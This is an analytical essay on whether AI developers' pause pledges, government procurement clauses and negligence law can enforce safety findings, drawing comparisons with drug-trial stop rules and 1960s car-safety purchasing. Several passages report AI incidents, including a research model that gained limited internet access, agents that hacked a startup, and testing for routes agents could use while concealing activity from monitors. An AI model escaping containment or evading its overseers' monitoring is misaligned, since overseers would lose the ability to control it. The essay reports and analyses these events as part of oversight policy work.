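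## Do stop rules hold when stopping is costly?

Before a drug company starts a large clinical trial, it writes down which results would end the trial early. Companies have kept to such rules even after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug. The reasons these rules work matter for AI safety because AI developers have made promises that sound similar.

### How a clinical trial stops early

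A drug trial can run for years, so statisticians check the results several times along the way to find out early if the drug is killing people, or if half the patients are going without a treatment that would save them. These checks are called *interim analyses*.

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false positive. By convention, a result is significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of looking significant at any one check. If the company checks five times and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. It would be 23% ($1 - 0.95^5$) if the checks were independent, but each one includes all the data from the earlier ones, so their results tend to agree.

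In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock worked out how strict each check has to be. Let $Z_k$ be the difference between the two groups of patients at check $k$, divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). A single check at the 5% level requires $|Z|$ to exceed 1.96. Pocock looked for a higher limit $c$ that would keep the chance of a false positive at 5% across all $K$ checks together:

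$$P\left(|Z_k| > c \text{ for at least one } k \le K\right) = 0.05$$

For five equally spaced checks, $c$ is about 2.41, which means that each check has to reach the 1.6% level.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false positive without correction | Pocock's level for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |

The drawback is that a drug fails if its final result reaches only the 3% level, even though it would have passed if nobody had checked the results earlier. Many trials instead use a boundary that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, which is extremely strict at the first check and close to 5% at the last.

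While a clinical trial is running, a committee of outside doctors and statisticians usually sees the results and the company doesn't, because the company would be tempted to declare success after a good early result or wait for better luck after a bad one. The committee normally only makes recommendations, and the company decides. But a company that ignored a warning about deaths would have to answer to the ethics committees that approved the trial and the regulators who can halt it. When the US Food and Drug Administration halts a trial, the company can't restart it until the agency agrees that the company has fixed the problem.

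In December 2006, one of these committees was monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug on which Pfizer had spent about $800 million. Among roughly 15,000 patients, 82 had died in the group taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. On a Saturday, the committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended it that day and gave up the drug. Its shares fell by about a tenth the following Monday.

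The medical rule has five parts:

1. A quantity that somebody measures, such as the number of deaths in each group.
2. A boundary, the value of that quantity at which the trial should stop.
3. A schedule of checks.
4. An independent judge, who sees the results and gains nothing if the trial continues.
5. A rule for restarting, which includes who has to agree.

Committees can still use their judgement, and many treat the boundary as a guide. But the company can't quietly loosen the boundary after a bad check, because an ethics committee has to approve changes to the plan.

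### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It also committed to test whether a model had reached the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months.

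This was a fairly complete stop rule. It had a schedule, some quantities to measure and a provision that training could resume once the safeguards were in place. But Anthropic judged its own results and had not yet set the boundaries for the higher levels. Other companies wrote similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones and found that all set conditions for halting development, and that all three companies intended to explore outside or board oversight.

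Anthropic had also promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, so that each limit would be set before any model approached it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, its policy by then contained general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The change was shown on its website, but only in a marked-up comparison of the two versions.

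Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed much more. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. It argued mainly that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that the highest levels required some safeguards that no company could provide alone.

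Anthropic has a point, since a company that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. A promise it expected to break would also mislead governments that relied on it. But the new condition will rarely apply, because Anthropic would seldom have a significant lead. Dario Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore be free to continue in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

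In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to restore its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk, but the companies publish their policies, so anyone can check whether the wording changed.

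None of the four companies is publicly known to have broken a pause pledge by training past a boundary it had set. They changed the pledges instead, which draws some criticism but rarely loses a company customers. A drug company would find this much harder because it needs outside approval to change its plan.

A company that won't pause alone could still promise to tell the government whenever a model crosses a threshold without the planned safeguards. The institute recommends something like this to OpenAI. Keeping such a promise would disrupt a company's business far less than pausing, so the company would have less reason to drop it.

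### What made developers pause in 2026

Before OpenAI's first pause that summer, its *Preparedness Framework* already required sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

That rule applied when OpenAI paused some of its Astra work in August because it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. This is the best example from 2026 of an existing rule contributing to a pause.

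The causes of the wider training pause that month are harder to separate, because it followed both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it was tightening its standards as models improved, not only responding to the break-in.

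Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that work would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements for restarting, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But OpenAI wrote those requirements after the break-in and decided for itself when a project met them. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time.

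OpenAI has a smaller, much more precise stop rule. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, Help Net Security reports. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch, though OpenAI's own staff still judge whether it has been met. Following the rule also causes little disruption, since most alerts would interrupt one piece of work while the rest of the company's training continued.

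OpenAI paused training in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. Its Preparedness Framework tied safeguards to capability levels and did not provide for a general halt after an escape. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the weaknesses its own agents had found in its defences.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI was reassured because it had not found a route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This was a sensible thing to test, but OpenAI described the result three weeks after the restart, and "trivially" does not rule out routes that take some effort. METR and Redwood Research had also found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had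 patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this by late October.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer promised such a pause. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

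A software engineer's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, disputes how much the delay proves. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, so the news was partly old. The engineer still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

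We can't tell from the stock market how much the delay hurt Anthropic. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Pfizer's shares fell when it stopped its trial, but Pfizer lost a product, while Anthropic only postponed one. Amodei called six weeks "substantial". METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about 12 weeks of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic kept smaller research projects going and released new models on 9 November, which reduced its losses.

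Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false pass, just as repeated looks at a drug trial's data raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe training run, and the company starts the run as soon as one check clears it. Over five independent checks, an unsafe run has a 41% chance of going ahead ($1 - 0.9^5$). Repairs between checks would make a later pass more believable, but the company should still make each check stricter if it expects to need several.

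In each of these pauses, the people who chose to stop also decided when to restart, so none of the pauses tested whether a rule would hold when leaders wanted to continue.

### Reviews before training

In September 2026 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for common safety standards, limits on how fast AI could progress unchecked, and outside evaluators with access like employees have. He did not say how much progress would be too much. Sam Altman agreed with the general idea and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too.

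Altman also thought that older safety frameworks focused too much on releasing finished models. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. If the company follows through, somebody has to argue that a run is safe before it starts, which is better than looking for reasons to stop it once it is running. At the United Nations that month, Altman said developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control.

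OpenAI's detailed guidelines, published on 29 September, were more modest. The company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning. It recommended that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which this would block further work, but it has not said what those levels should be.

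On 18 November OpenAI extended its safety reviews beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI considers whether its combined safeguards are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This gives OpenAI a review schedule that fits how risk grows as a model gains access to more systems. But the post doesn't specify which result would fail a review, or whether anyone has to consult the advisory group.

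### A limit based on text prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a quantity that all developers could use. In an essay on 22 November he asked them to agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

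$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI disclosed, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began solving open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity falls from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 at a log-perplexity of 0.68.

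Perplexity is useful for a stop rule because developers can measure it throughout pretraining, and it usually improves smoothly enough to predict. They could therefore stop before building a model that crosses the limit, whereas a test of hacking ability needs a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo both welcomed the disclosure.

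The scores are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, because each company uses its own text and its own way of dividing it into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. Model A divides them into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Model B divides them into 200 tokens and scores 0.90 per token, for a total of 180. B's lower total means it predicted the text better, but its score per token is worse. Dividing the totals by the number of characters corrects for the different tokens and gives 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B.

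Differences in training data still matter, since a model trained on a lot of similar text will score better on a test. An independent tester with a private collection of text could reduce this problem. OpenAI took its test text from its internal code, so outsiders can't check the scores, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

A more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Models that reason step by step can do much more without predicting text any better. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. A limit that allowed GPT-4 with a little room to spare would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 too. Perplexity could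 be one of several limits, but a developer that relied on it alone could build a dangerous model without reaching the limit.

Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted developers to wait at each limit until they reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Reuters reported that he did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

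Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into company policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. They cited the September pause, which they said came "at a real competitive cost", as a reason for shared standards. They did not say where the first threshold should be, who would decide whether a company could pass it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

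### Waiting periods and a power to block

On the same day as the OpenAI statement, Amodei published a second essay. He wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "infeasible and undesirable" but that companies had to slow down. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security research can go ahead during that time.

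The waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Its effect on speed is small. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can't start on the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and the 90-day wait that Amodei suggests for a future law would lengthen it by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the work during the wait.

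Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the law that Amodei wants:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models and audit companies. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
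- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend this.
- Officials could block a model that reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The proposals and Anthropic's new measures have different gaps when measured against the five parts of the medical rule:

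| Rule or proposal | Quantity | Boundary | Schedule | Independent judge | Rule for restarting or continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Not specified | None | None | Evaluators with access, but no stated power to halt work | None |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Several kinds of evidence | None published | Before major reinforcement learning runs | None required | A convincing case |
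| OpenAI's staged reviews | Strength of the combined safeguards | None published | Before each new stage | None required | A passed review |
| Pachocki's limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not named | A milestone in monitoring, not yet defined |
| Altman and Brockman's statement | Perplexity and other tests | Not yet set | At each threshold | Not named | Sufficient safeguards, mainly monitoring at first |
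| Anthropic's six-week delay | Progress on security and alignment | None published | A review in January | None | Anthropic's own satisfaction |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a model advances the frontier | None published | After training | None | The end of 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability and the matching safeguards | For officials to set | At training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers | Officials' approval |

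None of these stop rules has a published numerical limit. Drug trials use a 5% significance level that nobody has proved is right, and the convention works because everyone accepts it before seeing the results. AI developers could likewise choose a provisional limit with an expiry date, which would answer the defence that nobody yet knows the right number. A poorly chosen limit would sometimes stop a safe model, so crossing the first one should probably trigger an outside review and a short wait instead of an indefinite halt.

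On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo is sending six people for four months and can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September.

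The published terms don't let the assessors stop a training run. A trial committee usually can't order a halt either, so OpenAI could give its assessors similar influence without giving up the final decision. It would have to ask them for a recommendation before each major run, let them publish it, and explain in writing whenever it went ahead against their advice.

Altman says that AI companies don't need to wait for legislation to start building public confidence. They can choose a boundary and let outsiders see the results without new laws, but keeping to that boundary is harder when a competitor is about to overtake them. Pfizer's committee had the backing of regulators, who could have halted the trial if the company had refused.

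## Can buyers enforce safety findings through contracts?

A customer can demand a safety test without a new law. It can refuse to buy from a developer that won't run the test, and it can make the test a contract requirement that a court can enforce. This would give developers a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own resolve, provided that the customer wants safety and the developer needs its business.

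### What goes into a clause

A complete procurement clause has five parts:

- *A required property.* The buyer states what the system must do or avoid, with a limit.
- *Evidence.* The seller has to show that the system meets the limit, usually with test results.
- *Notice of changes.* A hospital bed stays the same after delivery, but a developer can replace a chatbot overnight.
- *A right to inspect.* The buyer, or a tester it chooses, can check the seller's results.
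- *A remedy.* The seller loses something if the system fails.

A hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients could turn the research on sycophancy into a clause like the following. It is an illustration and comes from no real contract:

> The supplier will test each new version before patients use it, measuring how often it drops a correct medical answer when the user objects and how often it accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests. The new version's failure rate on each test may not exceed that of the version in use when the parties signed by more than two percentage points. The supplier will give 30 days' notice of each update and send the hospital the results. The hospital may repeat the tests with questions that the supplier has not seen. If a version fails, or arrives without notice, the hospital may suspend use and payment immediately, and the supplier will keep the previous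 version running for 90 days. If the supplier has not repaired the fault by then, the hospital may cancel and recover the cost of switching.

The fixed comparison guards against slow decline, and the separate limits keep a gain on one test from hiding a loss on the other. The parties also need to agree on the number of questions. Suppose the chatbot fails 10% of the time and testers draw fresh questions for each version. With 1,000 questions per test, an unchanged chatbot would exceed the two-point margin by chance about 7% of the time, but with 4,000 it almost never would.

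The fifth paragraph matters most in practice, because a right to suspend is of little use to a hospital that has no other version to go back to.

### The cars the government bought

The US government has used its purchasing to make cars safer before. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) recounts that American carmakers in the 1950s generally believed that safety put buyers off and that customers wouldn't pay for it. The companies spent hardly anything on safety research. In 1956, Congressman Kenneth Roberts of Alabama began hearings on car safety, which led in 1964 to a law about the government's own cars.

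*Public Law 88-515*, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1964, allowed the federal government to buy a passenger vehicle only if it had the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The law exempted vehicles for combat and military training. GSA had a year to publish its standards, which would apply to vehicles built at least a year and 90 days after publication. It met the deadline. A library record of GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* gives a publication date of 30 June 1965 and an effective date of 28 September 1966. The 17 standards covered cars of the 1967 model year.

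Carmakers started adding safety features before they had to. By March 1965, three months before GSA published anything, Chrysler, Ford and American Motors had announced that they would make rear seat belts standard (Lewis, 1965, *Report From the Editor*). Time's *Autos* reports that General Motors then made six safety features standard on all its 1966 cars, including padded dashboards. For 1967 it added a steering column that collapses in a crash, and separate front and rear brakes.

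These companies changed every car they sold, although the government bought only a small fraction of them. One likely reason is that building a safer version only for the government would have cost more per car and led other customers to ask why their cars were less safe.

It is uncertain how much of this the purchasing law caused. Time credited pressure from Congress in general, and by the 1966 model year about 30 states had their own laws requiring front seat belts. At a Senate hearing in February 1966, Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council said that GSA's standards were prompting changes in all vehicles. Senator Abraham Ribicoff flatly disagreed, and doubted that the industry would have accepted some of the items if senators hadn't called it to testify.

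The law's effect on later regulation is much easier to trace. In September 1966 Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, which covered all new cars. It gave officials less than five months to issue the first national standards and told them to base these on existing ones. GSA's were ready, and 16 of the 22 original standards for passenger cars drew at least partly on them, according to Bunch and Kubacki.

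The steering column is an example of this process. Crash research, mainly at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had identified an energy-absorbing column as one of the best ways to prevent deaths and injuries. General Motors and others then worked on the design for more than eight years. GSA wrote a standard for the column, and the national regulator rewrote it as a rule for every car. The rule limited the force on a test body's chest to 2,500 pounds when it hit the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour. By then all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already met the limit.

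According to Bunch and Kubacki, the industry supported every original standard except one on wheel nuts and discs, which had no research behind it. It did so largely because most of the equipment was already in production. This suggests that a rule is easier to impose once some sellers have shown they can meet it.

The cars did get safer. In 1976, Congress's audit office, GAO, studied accident records from North Carolina and New York and found 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966–68 models than in those involving earlier ones. Some of the 1966–68 cars were built before GSA's standards took effect and others were built under the national rules, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the purchasing law alone.

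GSA did not stay ahead for long. The 1966 Act let governments demand more of their own vehicles than the national standards did, but in 1970 the NTSB was urging GSA to "again" set advanced standards. A price cap was part of the problem. Walberg (1968) reports that the head of GSA's supply service told a Senate hearing that the law limited the price of a government sedan to $1,500. As prices rose, the agency complained of a lack of bids. Suppliers may not bid when a buyer demands a better product at a fixed price.

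### What governments make AI sellers prove

The White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test a "high-impact" system, one that strongly affects people's rights or safety, before relying on it. They must also assess its likely effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum practices. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires agencies to write contracts that protect government data, let them monitor performance, and keep them from depending on a single vendor. Both memoranda put the main duty on the agency. Sellers have to supply information for the assessment, but neither memorandum sets a score that their products must reach.

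In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard contract clause of its own. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had all five parts of a procurement clause:

| Part | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Required property | Truthful and politically neutral answers, with no numerical limit |
| Evidence | Existing documents, such as system cards, when the government asks for them |
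| Notice of changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens safety guardrails |
| Right to inspect | Automated government tests at any time, with benchmarks the government may keep secret |
| Remedy | Suspension until the seller fixes the problem, and some costs if it fails the truthfulness and neutrality rules |

The right to inspect was strong because a seller can't train its model on questions it has never seen. The notice period was weak because a notice could have met the deadline and still arrived after the episode was over, as OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days. Another provision would have helped more. Sellers were to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, before replacing it.

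The same draft barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies". Sellers would have had to report weaker guardrails, but their systems could not have refused government work because of guardrails the sellers had chosen themselves.

After contractors objected, GSA postponed the clause and published a new draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version pulled back from a broad licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The new draft also required the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause. According to the legal publisher PubK's summary, its main requirements concern who owns government data, who may see it and how fast a contractor must report an incident. These requirements protect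 the government's information more than they protect people who rely on a model's answers.

The June draft does extend duties further up the supply chain, to model developers who never signed the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Without this, a contractor could promise something that only the developer can deliver. But PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no dealings with the contractor. The clause was still a draft when PSC commented in August.

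The European Union's model contractual clauses require more evidence about the system itself. A group of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated them in March 2025. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier must run a risk management process, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and meet levels of accuracy and robustness set in the contract. The buyer can audit all of this. But the clauses are voluntary, and a town hall that uses them still has to choose the accuracy and robustness levels itself.

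### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that within 180 days contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work.

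Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which permitted any lawful use and dealt with surveillance and weapons mainly by referring to existing law. After a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Anthropic sued over its designation.

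Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an essay for the website Lawfare, argues that contracts are a poor way to settle such questions. She teaches government procurement law, and most of her case rests on what happens when the government breaks a promise:

1. Under the normal federal purchasing rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. The decision may come months or years after the use it objected to.
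2. Anthropic's agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal outside those rules. The usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply to it, so the seller has only the rights it negotiated. OpenAI has not said what type of agreement it signed.
3. When a contract permits whatever is lawful, the government decides in the moment what the law allows.
4. A seller can end the contract, but only after the disputed use has happened. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until it had a replacement.

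Tillipman thinks technical controls may protect better than contract terms, since OpenAI runs the filters on its own servers and can block a use as it happens. But Hegseth's order appears to cover filters too, and Altman told staff that the government might work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide these matters. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can rewrite it quickly, as happened with OpenAI's over a weekend.

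Her argument about sellers who try to restrain a government is convincing. It applies much less to a government that wants a safer product, because the government can then use the powers she describes to promote safety. For example, an agency can suspend a tool immediately and settle any dispute over money afterwards.

Whether a buyer uses that power to promote safety depends on what it wants. In September 2026 Mother Jones relayed a report by the Intercept that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". This need not be reckless, since soldiers have legitimate questions about explosives that a public chatbot would refuse to answer, and some refusals are mistakes. But a buyer can write a maximum refusal rate into a contract as easily as a sycophancy score, and if the maximum is low enough, the seller may have to remove safeguards that a safety researcher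 would want to keep.

### Tools that arrive without a contract

Purchasing rules affect only the AI that goes through the purchasing process. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that AI was often acquired outside the conventional process.

AI can reach a city office outside the usual purchasing process in several ways. An employee who opens a free account accepts the developer's standard terms, and no purchasing officer sees them. A subscription can cost too little for the office to have to invite bids. A supplier can also add a chatbot to software that the city bought years earlier, under a contract that doesn't mention AI. Interviews in seven cities can't show how much AI arrives by each route, but none of these routes depends on anything unusual about those cities.

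GSA's June draft would leave part of this gap open because, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, it does not apply to AI embedded in common commercial products. The exemption is understandable, since few suppliers would renegotiate a contract for office software over one new feature. But an official can get the same bad advice from a chatbot inside a word processor as from one the agency bought separately. A buyer could cover both by requiring suppliers to get its consent before they switch on any new AI feature.

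A very low price also makes withholding payment a weaker remedy. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Withholding $1 puts no financial pressure on a developer, although the developer may still worry about losing the full-price contract it hopes to sign later.

### When a buyer has enough leverage

Suppose that a safety test costs a developer $C$ a year, that $n$ buyers demand it, and that each is worth $V$ a year in profit. If the developer thinks each buyer would really leave with probability $q$, it gains by running the test when

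$$C < n\,q\,V$$

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $1 million and each hospital's contract is worth $40,000 to that developer. One hospital cannot get the test by itself. If hospitals threaten not to buy without the test, and the developer expects half of them to follow through, more than 50 have to ask. They also have to ask for the *same* test, because 50 different tests would cost far more than one. This need to coordinate is the best argument for model clauses, even voluntary ones. An insurer that made the test a condition of cover would add to the pressure.

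The formula also suggests that buyers may well get tests, notice of updates and access to an older version, which a developer can provide at little expense, but that they can't expect a pause in training. A developer that paused could lose its lead over its rivals, and few customers bring in enough business to justify that. Even the Pentagon, with up to 200 million dollars to offer, could not make Anthropic give up its two limits. It got most of what it wanted by going to OpenAI instead. A hospital that wants a less flattering chatbot can also switch developers, but only if another developer is willing to sell one.

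The probability $q$ is the part a buyer controls. It falls as staff come to rely on a product, because the developer can see that they would struggle without it. The Pentagon could formally ban Claude, but its commanders still needed it during a war. A hospital that wants the developer to believe it would use its right to suspend has to keep a second supplier or its old way of working ready, and pay for that even in years when nothing goes wrong.

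## Can courts and insurers enforce safety findings?

A hospital can enforce only the contract terms it negotiated, but a patient harmed by a chatbot can sue the developer without having negotiated any. In the United States, the basic claim is *negligence*, which means that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. A published finding can help prove that the developer should have foreseen the harm and that a precaution was available. Failing to act on the finding can make the developer liable if a court decides that a careful developer would have acted.

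### How much care is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its loss, after it broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. He compared the burden of a precaution ($B$) with the probability of harm without it ($P$) and the size of the loss ($L$). Skipping the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

If a precaution only reduces the risk, $P$ is the size of the reduction. The safeguard in the earlier example costs a developer 40 million dollars a year and makes a serious accident two percentage points less likely. That reduction is worth 90 million a year to other people (0.02 × 4.5 billion), so a developer that leaves the safeguard out is negligent. The threat of a lawsuit also changes what the developer would choose, because if it has to compensate everyone for the accidents the safeguard would have prevented,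 the safeguard saves it 100 million a year instead of 10 million.

Juries seldom see numbers like these, but research can help them judge each term. The free sycophancy tests of 2022 and 2023 are good evidence that $B$ was small. They are much weaker evidence about $P$ and $L$, because the researchers counted flattering comments and abandoned answers, not injuries. In 2024 a developer could plausibly have argued that such results did not make a death foreseeable. That argument became much harder to make after the reports of harm in spring 2025.

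A developer might also point out that its competitors didn't run the tests either. Hand rejected a similar defence in the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand ruled that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts decide what care requires.

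The case is a slightly weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The trial judge had found that nearly all tugs on that coast carried a radio, often the captain's own, so Hand was requiring a precaution that was already common. Radios were also known to work, whereas in 2023 nobody had shown that a sycophancy test would prevent injuries.

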